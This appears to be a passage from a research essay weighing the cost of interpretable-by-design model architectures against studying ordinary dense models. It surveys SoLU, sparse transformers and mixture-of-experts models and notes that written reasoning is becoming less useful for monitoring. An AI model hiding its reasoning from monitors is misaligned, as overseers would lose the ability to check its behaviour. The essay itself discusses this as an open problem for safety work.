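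Even given these objections, an interpretable design could still improve a lot on ordinary models. Neurons in ordinary models may have recognisable functions, but each prediction still depends on tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A design that cut this number sharply would be worth some loss of capability. SoLU-style designs look less attractive because they mainly make single neurons easier to interpret.

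At a multiplier of 2, the extra training cost alone is $100 million, which could instead pay 200 researchers $500,000 each to study the ordinary model for a year. The interpretable design is worth the extra money only if the developer would learn more from it than from those researchers.

### Whether any frontier developer has adopted such a design

No frontier developer appears to have announced a commercial model whose architecture was chosen for interpretability. Anthropic trained a SoLU model with about 50 billion parameters in 2022 but later turned to sparse autoencoders, which work on ordinary models. OpenAI describes its sparse transformers as much smaller than frontier models. To get around their inefficiency, it suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. Guide Labs sells access to an interpretable model,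 Steerling-8B, but its benchmark scores are closer to those of Llama 2 7B than to those of frontier models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved further towards studying the models it already has. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on decomposing models completely into understandable parts, but now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activations for misbehaviour.

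Developers are losing another way to see what a model is doing. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers should be willing to give up more capability for readable internals. So far, Anthropic has responded by building better tools for dense models.

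Frontier developers use one kind of architecture, the mixture of experts, that seems to make neurons more readable. They adopted it to save compute, and the cleaner neurons that Herbst, Lee and Wermter found in such models were a side effect. Developers keep the architectures of the largest commercial models secret, so it is unclear how much this helps with those models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders also can't tell whether Goodfire's findings apply to them, though at least some of the work probably carries over.
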